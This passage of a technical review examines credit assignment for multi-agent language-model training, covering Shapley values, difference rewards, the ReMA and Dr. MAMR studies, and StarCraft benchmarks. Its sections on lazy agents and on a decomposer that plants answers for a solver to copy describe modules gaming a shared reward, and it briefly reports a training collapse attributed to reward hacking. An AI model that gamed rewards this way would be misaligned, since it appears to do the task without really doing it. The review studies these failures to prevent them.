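SHARP's average is 1.75 points higher than MATPO's, a relative gain of about 6%. The paper's abstract reports a 14.05% gain over multi-agent systems, but this is relative to the mean of four systems, one of which had no training. More than half of the lead over MATPO comes from MuSiQue, the only benchmark with training questions. With 200 test questions, a MuSiQue score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. SHARP led on all four benchmarks, which is encouraging, but its lead on any one of them could be due to chance.

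The paper also tested the two kinds of marginal credit separately on MuSiQue. The score was 47.00 with neither, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only and 50.76 with both. The paper interprets this as synergy, since the combined gain of 3.76 points is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. But on 200 questions, the separate gains amount to about one and two questions, so these results are weak evidence of how the two kinds of credit interact.

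Harmful worker calls, meaning those with negative credit, fell from 5.48% to 4.40% of the total, and useful calls rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. These are the paper's closest measures of whether the workers were still contributing, and both improved. But they come from the same masking test that supplied the training reward, so they aren't an independent check.

Even after training, about 83% of calls made no difference to whether the answer was right. The paper suggests that much of this tool use is redundant or neutral. Leave-one-out credit can't distinguish a neutral call that found nothing relevant from a redundant one that found a crucial fact another worker also found. Removing both workers at once would reveal the difference, and the full Shapley formula includes the coalition without them.

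### Lazy agents in ReMA

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied free riding in ReMA, the shared-reward method used as a comparison for CCPO. In ReMA, a meta-thinking module plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning module carries out the steps. They take turns until the meta-thinking module signals that the problem is finished. Both modules use the same weights with different prompts, and every turn gets the same advantage, computed from the final answer.

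Zhang and colleagues measured each module's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message at a time and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both modules had substantial influence. During ReMA's training, the reasoning module's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking module's grew.

In one example, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking module did the whole calculation in its first message. It accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, so it got 7!/2! = 2,520 instead of 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The reasoning module replied with a blank message and then, when told to finish, copied the 2,520.

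This is role absorption together with free riding. ReMA's prompts may have made it easier, because they asked the meta-thinking module to plan but did not tell it to leave the calculation to the reasoning module. Zhang and colleagues added that instruction and told the reasoning module never to give an empty or trivial reply. Influence became more balanced, but the reasoning module still had less of it than before training. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.0% before training, 74.4% after ReMA's training and 75.6% with the new prompts. These differences are too small to show whether the lazy behaviour affected accuracy.

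### The effect of dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues blame part of the problem on a detail of ReMA's training objective. To keep long conversations from dominating, ReMA divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, $T$. The update from turn $t$ is therefore

$$g_t = \frac{1}{T} Z_t,$$

where $Z_t$ is the usual policy-gradient step for that turn. Suppose two attempts share the same first turn and both succeed with an advantage of +1, but one takes two turns and the other takes four. Each turn of the short attempt gets a weight of 1/2, while each turn of the long one gets 1/4. Training reinforces the short attempt twice as strongly. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied messages did have fewer turns than the others, so this could reinforce laziness.

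However, the argument is incomplete, because dividing by $T$ favours long failures as well as short successes. If both attempts fail with an advantage of −1, the weights are −1/2 for the short attempt and −1/4 for the long one, so training discourages the short attempt more strongly. Zhang and colleagues write the opposite, that the short attempt is penalized less. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, the two effects cancel on average, because GRPO's advantages are centred on zero. The division could still make lazy behaviour spread faster when short attempts succeed more often, but it doesn't by itself create a preference for fewer turns.

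### Dr. MAMR pays for influence

Dr. MAMR, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, stops dividing by the number of turns and adds a reward for influence. For each message, it compares the probability of the next message with and without the current one in view:

$$\Delta\ell = \log p_{\text{mask}} - \log p_{\text{full}}.$$

It then averages this number over all messages, from any attempt, that express nearly the same idea. It finds these messages by comparing vectors that a small language model produces from them. Averaging makes the estimate less dependent on one choice of words or one continuation. The paper calls the score Shapley-inspired, but it has little in common with Shapley values because it removes only one message at a time, never evaluates a smaller coalition, and measures the effect on the next message instead of the final reward.

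The sign in the formula also appears to be wrong. Suppose the next message has a log-probability of −20 when the current message is visible and −50 when it is hidden. The current message matters, but its score is −50 − (−20) = −30, while a message that changes nothing scores 0. Dr. MAMR rescales the scores and adds them to the advantage with a positive weight of 0.1, and none of the rescaling steps in the paper reverses the sign. The formula as printed would therefore penalize influence. Since the reasoning module's influence rose steadily during Dr. MAMR's training, the code probably uses the opposite sign.

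Dr. MAMR also lets the reasoning module discard its earlier messages and start again, and rewards a restart if hiding those messages makes a correct final answer more likely or an incorrect one less likely. To teach the module how to restart, Dr. MAMR trained it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a fresh start.

These are the average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes:

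| Model size | One model trained with GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7B | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14B | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

ReMA's two modules did worse than a single model at every size, and Dr. MAMR did better. With the 7B model, ReMA's reward also fell to zero after about 150 training steps, while Dr. MAMR's training remained stable. The comparison may not have been equal, because Dr. MAMR trained on the DeepScaleR dataset, but ReMA's 7B score on MATH500 is the same 74.4% as in the earlier experiment, which used a different training set.

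The ablations, in which Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the 7B system at a time, give a better idea of what helped:

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| Still divides by the number of turns | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| No influence reward | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| No restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |
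| ReMA | 13.33 | 50.00 | 57.92 | 42.58 |

Removing the influence reward caused the largest drop on three of the four tests and tied for the largest on AIME24. The seven-point drop on OlympiadBench is more informative than the drops on AIME24 and AMC23, which have only 30 and 40 problems. Without either the influence reward or the change to turn weighting, the pair scored below the single GRPO model on both Gaokao2023en and OlympiadBench. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding modules for influence can improve a team that has become lazy.

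But a module can be influential and wrong. In the ELLIPSE example, the meta-thinking module's wrong calculation had a decisive influence on its partner, which copied it. A planted answer would also score highly, because the solver's reply would be hard to predict without it. The influence reward rewards the reasoning module for writing something its partner will use, but it doesn't penalize the meta-thinking module for doing the calculation. Only the reward for the final answer depends on whether the content was right, and no part of the reward depends on which module was supposed to produce it.

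Zhang and colleagues also tried adding scores from a separate model that scores each reasoning step. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. But the formula in the paper adds these scores to the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities rather than to the advantage. If the code did the same, we can learn little from the collapse about whether scoring individual steps could prevent laziness.

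### Bargaining over Shapley values

Some systems use Shapley values to divide rewards among agents with separate goals. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has language models negotiate payments to one another, without any training. In its simplest game, one agent can pull a lever at a cost of 1 so that another can escape through a door and gain 10. A selfish agent has no reason to pull the lever, because only the other agent benefits. Together they gain 9, and because neither gains anything without the other, the Shapley value gives each of them 4.5. The agent that escapes should therefore pay 5.5 to the agent that pulled the lever.

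For longer tasks, the agents are supposed to estimate their Shapley values once the work is done. The formula that Hua and colleagues print for this step replaces each coalition's marginal contribution with the contribution to the full team:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N,\; i \notin S} w_S\,\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\big].$$

The weights $w_S$ are the same as before and add up to one, and the bracketed term no longer depends on $S$, so the sum is again leave-one-out credit. In the lever game, it would give each agent the whole gain of 9, and the agents would have to bargain over how to divide it.

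Hua and colleagues tested the method on a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. They compared the rewards with a benchmark based on how much code and how many decisions, documents and bug fixes each role produced. For a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, compared with benchmarks of 5% to 12% for the officer and 31% to 47% for the programmer. Most of the other rewards were close to the benchmark. But the benchmark counts output without considering how it affected the result or which role was supposed to produce it. For example, it credited the reviewer with seven lines of code.

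### Systems that evaluate whole coalitions

A few systems run or score smaller teams, mostly for analysis or management rather than training. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes agents of several sizes that propose strategies for a task and vote on one another's proposals. It computes Shapley values by running the system with only some of the agents. Without a shared memory, the largest agent, with 32 billion parameters, had the highest Shapley value in every category, even in settings where another agent was chosen for the task more often. Much of its contribution came from judging the other agents' proposals, which a count of completed tasks would have missed. Coalition values can therefore show useful work that isn't visible in the final output.

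In *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026), three agents manage a portfolio of cryptocurrencies. Each of the seven possible coalitions produces its own portfolio, so the system can compare how they would have performed. It averages the resulting Shapley credit with equal shares and uses the result to help set each agent's weight in later decisions. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) subtracts each agent's running cost from the value of a coalition, and proposes predicting an agent's credit before deciding whether to call it. Under that rule, an expensive planner that takes over a cheap solver's work would at least have to add enough value to cover its own cost.

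The easiest case for Shapley credit is a team whose members don't interact. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests this case with three agents that solve separate parts of a medical question before the system combines their outputs. When contributions add up, each agent gets the same credit whatever order the agents join in, so there is no need to average over coalitions. Pipelines like Cao and colleagues' are harder because each module changes what the next one receives.

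*CASI* (2026) trains a retrieval agent with coalition credit, treating the agent's individual actions as the members of the team. An evaluator estimates each coalition's value, which takes less compute than replaying the coalition, and the paper checks these estimates against replays. Where the replays showed that adding an action mattered, the evaluator matched them on whether it helped or hurt only 59% of the time. The Shapley credits computed from the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the replayed credits, and the two methods picked the same most valuable action 33% of the time. Errors in the coalition values carry over into the Shapley credits, even though the formula itself is exact.

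### A full Shapley design for training modules

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most complete proposal for training modules on Shapley credit. The paper presents a theoretical framework and reports no experiments. Its running example is a data-analysis team with a Planner, a Database agent that writes queries and an Analyst that interprets the results.

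To find the value of a coalition, a program replays the original run up to the first turn of an absent module. From there, the present modules write new messages, and a fixed default supplies the absent modules' messages. This avoids removing a module while keeping its partners' reactions to it. Exact credit requires a value for each of the $2^n$ coalitions, so the proposal relies on sampling orderings of the modules for larger teams.

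The choice of default determines what the credit measures. A very weak default, such as random text, makes any specialist look extremely valuable, while one that is too strong hides a specialist's real contribution. Yang and colleagues suggest matching the default to the role, for example by having an absent Database agent return an empty table. Another option is to use a weaker model of the same kind, so that a large chemistry model gets credit only for what it adds beyond a small one.

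They use Shapley credit only for successful runs, arguing that a failed run has no reward to divide. But credits that add to zero can still be informative. Suppose a solver succeeds alone but fails when paired with a decomposer, which also fails alone. The decomposer's Shapley value is −1/2 and the solver's is +1/2, which correctly identifies the decomposer as the cause of the joint failure. *CASI* likewise warns that filtering runs by the full team's result would discard useful information about smaller coalitions.

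For failed runs, Yang and colleagues propose using a judge to find the first message that put the task off track, then training the module that sent it to prefer a corrected version. The judge would use binary search, checking the middle of the run and then the middle of whichever half contains the error. This is fast, but reliable only if a run that has gone wrong stays wrong. Yang and colleagues also want to reward later modules for repairing mistakes, and a successful repair could send the search to the wrong half.

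In a successful run, each module's credit is then divided among its messages. A judge labels each message +1, 0 or −1, and a module with $k$ messages and credit $\phi$ gives message $t$ the share

$$r_t = \phi\left(\frac{1}{k} + \lambda(s_t - \bar s)\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the label, $\bar s$ is the average label and $\lambda$ sets how much the labels matter. With a credit of 0.6, three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1, and $\lambda = 0.25$, the shares are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. They add up to 0.6 whatever the labels are.

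Yang and colleagues argue that this design discourages one module from dominating, partly because a module that duplicated another's work would earn almost nothing. That is true of leave-one-out credit, but Shapley credit divides the value between duplicates. In their example, if all three modules are necessary, each earns one third of the credit for a successful run. If the Planner also learns to write the queries, the Database agent becomes unnecessary and the Planner's share rises to one half.

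The message labels can't correct this. The proposal defines each label by whether the message moves in the same direction as the module's overall contribution, though it once describes the labels as a check on the module's intended role. Even if the judge used the second definition and marked down every query the Planner wrote, that credit would go to the Planner's other messages, and the Planner's total would still be one half.

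## Why a marginal contribution is not an assigned contribution

The hope that counterfactual credit will keep modules in their roles rests on an argument that its supporters rarely spell out. Li and colleagues come closest. They point out that CCPO gives a Thinker nothing for a run that would have succeeded without it, whereas a shared reward would have reinforced whatever it wrote. In their proposal for full Shapley credit, Yang and colleagues similarly expect that it "discourages competition and instead rewards cooperative contribution". Applied to role absorption, the argument has three premises:

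1. Modules absorb each other's jobs because a shared reward pays them for each other's work.
2. Counterfactual credit pays each module only for its own effect on the outcome.
3. A module's own effect is the work its designer assigned to it.

If all of this is true, a module gains nothing by taking over another's job, so modules stay in their roles.

### Does absorption come from paying modules for each other's work?

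In any single run, a shared reward credits modules for each other's work. When a good solver scores well despite a poor set of sub-questions, training makes those sub-questions more likely. But the solver would have scored well with many other sets too, so over many runs these undeserved rewards spread across everything the decomposer might have written and cancel out. On average, only the effect of the decomposer's own choice of message on the score remains. Credit for other modules' work therefore adds noise but doesn't push a module consistently in any direction.

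A decomposer that plants answers also earns its reward through its own actions. The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained took over its student's work even though the student was frozen and there was no second learner to confuse the credit. Cao and colleagues observed drift under a group baseline, which already removes some of the noise. The first premise plausibly explains why modules learn slowly, and perhaps why some become lazy, but it doesn't explain the planted answers.

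### Does counterfactual credit pay only for a module's own effect?

A hypothetical pipeline with invented numbers helps test the other two premises. A decomposer D and a solver S together answer 50% of questions correctly. Without D, S receives the original questions and answers 20% correctly. Without S, a simple program returns the final name that appears in D's sub-questions, which is right 10% of the time. Without either module, the pipeline always fails. The coalition values are therefore $v(D) = 0.1$, $v(S) = 0.2$ and $v(DS) = 0.5$.

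The pair's success rate exceeds the sum of the modules' separate rates by 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2, a surplus that neither module can produce alone. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, use a method of Shapley's to split any coalition's value into such amounts, each of which appears only when every member of some group is present. A difference reward gives each member the group's full amount, while the Shapley value divides it equally. D's difference reward is thus 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and its Shapley value is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. For S, the two figures are 0.4 and 0.3.

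So a module's "own effect" includes work that it could not have done without its partner, and it depends on how good that partner is. If S improved until it could answer 40% of questions without D, while the pair still scored 50%, D's difference reward would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 even if D's sub-questions stayed the same. Tumer and Wolpert note that this dependence is generally unavoidable. A private reward usually cannot both rank a module's options as the team reward does and be completely free of the other modules' influence.

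Existing systems aren't always designed to measure a module's own effect. CCPO has no difference reward for its Solver, and the SHARP method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* rewards its planner for what the workers contributed.

The premise still holds reasonably well for difference rewards, which measure how much the outcome depends on a module. But the shared reward, averaged over many runs, also reinforces a module only for the effect of its own choices. Rewarding modules for their own effects therefore can't by itself keep them in roles they abandon under the shared reward.

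### Is a module's own effect its assigned work?

The argument fails because a module can raise the score without doing its assigned job. It can do so in any way its output allows, and a language model's output can contain almost anything. An agent in the bar experiment could only choose which nights to attend, so it had no way to do another agent's job. A decomposer can write sub-questions, answers or both, so it can raise the score by doing another module's job.

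We can split module $i$'s difference reward into two parts,

$$D_i = A_i + O_i,$$

where $A_i$ is its assigned contribution and $O_i$ is whatever it adds by other means. Running the pipeline with a default in the module's place reveals only the sum.

Cao and colleagues' decomposer shows that much of a module's contribution can come from outside its role, since most of the pipeline's accuracy gain disappeared when training penalized departures from the role. The penalty may also have blocked some legitimate improvement, so the lost gain only roughly estimates what the decomposer achieved by leaving its role. If the solver's accuracy without the decomposer had stayed the same, the decomposer's difference reward would have risen by the whole gain, including the out-of-role part.

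*RLAD* (2025) describes the same problem in a pair of models where one writes abstractions, meaning general guidance, to help the other solve reasoning problems. The paper warns that, because the writer's reward depends on the solver's success, a writer that learns to solve the problem itself would still earn a high reward without producing the kind of guidance the designers wanted. To prevent this, it adds a prompt that tells the writer not to reveal the solution and a judge model that checks the guidance for the answer. These remedies address the out-of-role part of the writer's contribution directly and do not measure how much the guidance helped.

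### What happens to the credits when the decomposer plants answers

Suppose the decomposer in the hypothetical pipeline starts writing answers into its sub-questions. The program that stands in for a missing solver can copy these answers as well as the real solver can, so $v(D)$ rises until it equals $v(DS)$. The table shows two cases, one in which planting answers leaves the pair's score at 0.5 and one in which it raises the score to 0.7.

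| | Honest sub-questions | Planted answers, same score | Planted answers, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v(D)$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $v(S)$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $v(DS)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Decomposer's difference reward | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Solver's difference reward | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Decomposer's Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Solver's Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the decomposer plants answers and the score stays the same, the decomposer's difference reward doesn't change. The solver loses credit, although it didn't cause the change and can't stop the decomposer from planting answers. The Shapley value is worse because it doubles the decomposer's credit. The solver keeps a Shapley value of 0.1 only because it could still answer some questions without the decomposer.

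When planting also raises the score, the decomposer gets more under both rules than it did for honest work. Its difference reward rises by 0.2, the same amount as the team reward, and its Shapley value rises by 0.4.

### How the stand-in for the solver changes the result

These figures depend on a stand-in that can copy an answer. If the default for a missing solver is "no answer", the decomposer can never succeed without the solver, so $v(D)$ is zero whether or not the decomposer plants answers. If planting leaves the score at 0.5, the difference rewards stay at 0.3 for the decomposer and 0.5 for the solver, and the Shapley values stay at 0.15 and 0.35. If planting raises the score to 0.7, the solver's difference reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The solver then gets more credit for copying than it did for solving, because the pipeline can't deliver an answer without it.

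A third option is to use a frozen copy of the solver from before training. Suppose this copy gets 40% right with honest sub-questions. The choices then compare as follows when planting leaves the pair's score at 0.5:

| Stand-in for a missing solver | $v(D)$, honest | $v(D)$, planted | Solver's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0 | 0 | stays at 0.5 |
| Program that returns the last name | 0.1 | 0.5 | falls from 0.4 to 0 |
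| Frozen copy of the solver | 0.4 | 0.5 | falls from 0.1 to 0 |

With a frozen copy as the stand-in, the solver's credit does fall when another module absorbs its role, but that credit is small to begin with, so noise could easily hide the drop. The most revealing stand-in can't do the solver's job but can pass on an answer that another module has supplied.

### What each rule trains the decomposer to do

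Training depends on how a module's reward changes with its behaviour, so a credit's gradient matters more than its size. Let $\theta_D$ and $\theta_S$ be the parameters of the decomposer and the solver, and let each $v$ be an expected reward. Assume that the modules have separate weights and that the defaults are fixed, so they don't depend on what the modules write or learn. Then $v(S)$ doesn't depend on $\theta_D$, and $v(D)$ doesn't depend on $\theta_S$, so the subtracted term drops out of each module's gradient. Difference rewards therefore give each module the gradient of the team reward, as any valid counterfactual baseline does. Under both rules, training encourages planting when it raises the team reward and discourages it when it lowers the team reward.

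Garrido-Merchán gives a version of this result that doesn't involve gradients. A team has the same better-reply graph under difference rewards as under the shared reward. This graph shows every change that one agent could make alone to increase its own reward. Any path from honest decomposition to planted answers under the shared reward therefore also exists under difference rewards.

Economists and engineers who study distributed systems use the price of anarchy to compare the worst stable outcome agents can reach with the best possible one. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) notes that this measure is the same whether each agent receives its marginal contribution or the whole system's welfare.

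CCPO's results with a second training algorithm, GSPO, are roughly what we would expect if the average direction is the same. On MATH500, replacing the shared reward with CCPO changed accuracy by +1.4 points for one model, −2.6 for another and −0.2 for a pair of different models. Each figure comes from a single run on 500 problems, and CCPO's Solver receives a mixed signal, so the results are only a loose check.

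Shapley credit is different because it also includes the decomposer's value when the solver is missing. For two modules,

$$\phi_D = \tfrac12\, v(D) + \tfrac12\,\big[v(DS) - v(S)\big], \qquad \nabla_{\theta_D}\phi_D = \tfrac12 \nabla_{\theta_D} v(DS) + \tfrac12 \nabla_{\theta_D} v(D).$$

The last term trains the decomposer to succeed with nothing but a stand-in for the solver. In other words, it trains the decomposer to manage alone. Let $p$ be the probability that it plants an answer and $\theta$ the log-odds of $p$. If switching from honest sub-questions to planted answers changes $v(DS)$ by $\Delta_{DS}$ and $v(D)$ by $\Delta_D$, then

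$$\frac{d\phi_D}{d\theta} = \tfrac12\, p(1-p)\,(\Delta_{DS} + \Delta_D).$$

When planting answers leaves the pair's score unchanged, $\Delta_{DS}$ is 0 and $\Delta_D$ is 0.4, so Shapley credit rewards the decomposer for planting even though the team reward does not. Shapley credit can even reward planting that lowers the pair's score. If that score falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while $v(D)$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, $\Delta_{DS} + \Delta_D$ is still +0.2.

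A theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell explains what Shapley credit trains the modules to maximize. As *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities* (2024) recounts, every coalition game has a unique function, called its potential, that falls by exactly a player's Shapley value when that player leaves. For two modules it is

$$P = \tfrac12\,\big[v(DS) + v(D) + v(S)\big].$$

Each module's Shapley gradient is the gradient of $P$, so the pair performs gradient ascent on $P$ instead of the team reward. In the harmful case, $P$ rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while the team reward falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

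Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe the same divergence in games where agents choose which shared resources to use. If each agent receives its marginal contribution, the game's potential function equals total welfare, so the best possible outcome is always stable. With Shapley shares, even the best stable outcome in some cases achieves only half the possible welfare.

### When the assumptions fail

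The derivation assumes that the decomposer cannot affect $v(S)$. This assumption fails when all roles share one set of weights, as in SHARP and ReMA, because an update to the decomposer also changes the solver. Directly maximizing $v(DS) - v(S)$ could then make the solver worse at working alone. Ordinary policy-gradient training mostly avoids this by treating the subtracted score as a constant and updating only on what the modules wrote in the actual run. But an update meant for one role can still affect the other. SHARP also rescales each role's rewards by that role's mean and spread, which changes how much each role influences the shared weights.

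The effect of Shapley credit also depends on how a program computes it. In the replay method that Yang and colleagues propose, the decomposer's original message stays in place when the solver is missing, so the decomposer receives the extra incentive to succeed alone. When the decomposer is missing, the solver has to write a new answer, and it receives that incentive only if training also updates on the new answer. A program that updates only on the original run would therefore train the decomposer to be independent of the solver, but not the reverse.

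### Absorption that does not help the team

That the gradients are equal is also an argument for counterfactual credit. When absorption lowers the team reward, difference rewards and counterfactual baselines discourage it, and they may do so sooner if they reduce noise.

Suppose a careful reply from the solver gives a 55% chance of success and a blank reply gives 50%. Separating the two by two standard errors takes about 800 runs of each kind. If a good baseline removed three quarters of the variance, about 200 would be enough. Needing fewer runs could matter a great deal, because a module that has mostly stopped producing careful replies leaves few to learn from.

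Zhang and colleagues' results for ReMA suggest that unhelpful absorption does occur. ReMA's meta-thinking module took over most of the work, and the trained 7B pair did worse than a single trained model and averaged only 1.7 points more than an untrained pair prompted for the same two roles.

The influence reward in Dr. MAMR adds a new term to the advantage instead of subtracting a baseline, so it can change which behaviour training favours. Dr. MAMR's better results therefore don't show whether less noise alone would have been enough to produce them.

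Less noise may also come too late for a team that has already settled into absorption. Suppose the team reward depends on the two modules' habits as follows:

| | Solver works out answers | Solver copies |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer writes honest sub-questions | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Decomposer plants answers | 0.65 | 0.7 |

The best arrangement is for the decomposer to write honest sub-questions and the solver to work out the answers. But if the decomposer plants answers and the solver copies them, neither can improve the score by changing alone. The score would fall to 0.1 if only the decomposer switched to honest sub-questions, and to 0.65 if only the solver went back to working out answers. Both arrangements are stable under difference rewards, so which one a team reaches may depend on where training starts and on luck.

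### A fall in credit as an alarm

Counterfactual credit may be more useful for monitoring than for training. In the hypothetical pipeline, the solver's difference reward falls from 0.4 to 0 while the score holds steady or rises. A developer who measured this reward at intervals on a fixed set of questions would notice a change that can't be seen from accuracy alone. The surplus $v(DS) - v(D) - v(S)$ is also useful to track, because it goes from +0.2 to −0.2 as the modules stop complementing each other and start duplicating each other's work.

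Looking at only one module's credit can mislead. *Who Deserves the Reward?* reports that the planner's average credit was 0.454 without training, 0.480 after training on a shared reward and 0.508 with SHARP. The paper interprets the increase as better planning, but the decomposer's Shapley value also rises when the decomposer takes over the solver's job. The share of useful worker calls rose as well, which is better evidence for the paper's interpretation because we would expect that share to fall if the planner were absorbing the workers' jobs.

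The solver's credit can fall without any planting, which would be a false alarm. For example, a decomposer might learn to ask questions so simple that even a crude stand-in can answer them. A developer who notices a fall therefore still has to read the messages.

A difference reward can also understate how far a module has drifted from its role. Cao and colleagues' test with unrelated passages allows us to calculate this reward for the retrieved passages, using an unrelated passage as the default. It is 0.447 − 0.187 = 0.260 for the reader that had drifted and 0.380 − 0.030 = 0.350 for a reader trained with a penalty for leaving its role. The drifted reader's passages earn only about a quarter less credit. But in the evidence swap, the drifted reader followed the new passage only 59% of the time, compared with 87% for the reader trained with the penalty. Removing evidence tests whether the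 reader needs a relevant passage, while altering it tests whether the reader's answer depends on what the passage says.

### Credit designed around roles

Since defaults affect what a credit measures, a designer can try to choose them with the roles in mind, but this has limited influence on training. Any fixed default that replaces the decomposer drops out of the decomposer's own gradient. The solver's default affects the decomposer only under Shapley credit, through $v(D)$.

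If the solver's default is "no answer", $v(D)$ is always zero and the decomposer's Shapley gradient is half the team gradient. This removes the decomposer's incentive to do the task without the solver, but it also means $v(D)$ can't be used to detect whether the decomposer has learned to do so. A developer who uses Shapley credit could therefore train with this default and monitor with another.

To discourage planting that raises the score, the decomposer's reward has to change with its behaviour in a way that the team reward doesn't. SHARP's planner reward does this by falling when the workers become unnecessary. Suppose the decomposer received the solver's difference reward on top of the team reward, with the copying program as the stand-in. Honest sub-questions would earn 0.9, made up of a team reward of 0.5 and a difference reward of 0.4. Planted answers would earn 0.5 if the score stayed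 the same and 0.7 if it rose to 0.7, so the decomposer would do better to stay in its role.

This bonus works only with a suitable default for a missing solver. If the default is "no answer", honest sub-questions earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, while planted answers that raise the score to 0.7 earn 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The bonus would then strengthen the incentive to take over the solver's job instead of protecting it.

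Garrido-Merchán argues that rewarding one agent for another's success creates a different game, and that the designer should report this as a change to the problem rather than a way to speed up learning. A designer trying to prevent role absorption needs such a change whenever the team reward itself favours the shortcut.

The final table compares the rules on the hypothetical pipeline. Each entry is the change in the decomposer's reward when it switches from honest sub-questions to planted answers. For a counterfactual baseline, the entry is the difference in advantage between the two kinds of message. A positive entry means the rule encourages absorption, and a negative entry means the rule discourages it. The copying program stands in for the solver unless the table lists a different stand-in.

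| Credit rule | Absorption helps the team (score rises from 0.5 to 0.7) | Absorption makes no difference (score stays at 0.5) | Absorption harms the team (score falls from 0.5 to 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | +0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Difference reward | +0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Counterfactual baseline | +0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Shapley value | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Shapley value, with "no answer" for a missing solver | +0.1 | 0 | −0.05 |
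| Team reward plus the solver's difference reward | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

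## Results from multi-agent game benchmarks

Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines follow the same average gradient as a shared reward, so their practical value depends on how quickly and reliably agents learn with them. Most of the evidence comes from games, where training runs take little compute and the score is unambiguous. COMA, which has the longest record in games, did well in its first tests and badly in most later ones.

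### COMA's first tests

Foerster and colleagues set up four StarCraft battles between equal teams, with the game's built-in AI controlling the enemy. The shared reward was the damage a team inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus 10 points for each kill. A win added another 200 points and the team's remaining health. They trained each method 35 times and compared COMA with three kinds of rival. The first trained each agent separately. The second used a central critic that estimates only how good the current situation is. The third used a critic for joint actions, as COMA does, but subtracted the value of the situation instead of the counterfactual average. These are the percentages of battles won:

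| Battle | Separate agents (better version) | Situation critic | Joint-action critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The cleanest comparison is between COMA and a joint-action critic with an ordinary baseline, because only the baseline differs. COMA won by 4 to 10 points in all four battles, although the confidence intervals overlap in three of them. In the only battle with mixed units, however, COMA lost to a rule under which every unit runs into range and attacks one enemy at a time.

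### Larger benchmarks

Two years later, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) released SMAC, a set of 14 standard StarCraft II battles with 2 to 27 agents, in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. They compared COMA with three methods that learn values for actions. In IQL, each agent learns independently from the shared reward. VDN treats the team's value as the sum of the agents' values. QMIX combines the agents' values through a learned network in which a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's. VDN and QMIX therefore divide credit without estimating what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

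Averaged over the 14 battles, the median win rates were 65% for QMIX, 53% for VDN, 31% for IQL and 17.5% for COMA, which had a win rate of 0% in seven of the battles. A rule that sends the whole team after the nearest enemy won 19%.

Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the gap to sample efficiency, because the other three methods can learn repeatedly from stored battles while COMA needs fresh ones. If that were the whole explanation, the result would be weak evidence about counterfactual credit. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, corrected for this difference by giving methods that need fresh data ten times as many steps. They ran nine methods on 25 tasks, five times each, and tuned the settings separately for each family of tasks.

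COMA still had some of the lowest scores. One of its rivals, MAA2C, is essentially the situation critic that COMA had beaten in 2017. MAA2C now scored higher on all 19 tasks outside a set of very simple matrix games. A selection of average returns shows how much the gap varied:

| Task | COMA | MAA2C | Best of nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker guides a listener | −30.4 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
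| Agents spread out over landmarks | −204.3 | −129.9 | −126.6 |
| StarCraft, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 18.9 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| StarCraft, 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 3.2 | 6.7 | 21.2 |
| Foraging, 4 agents and 5 food items | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
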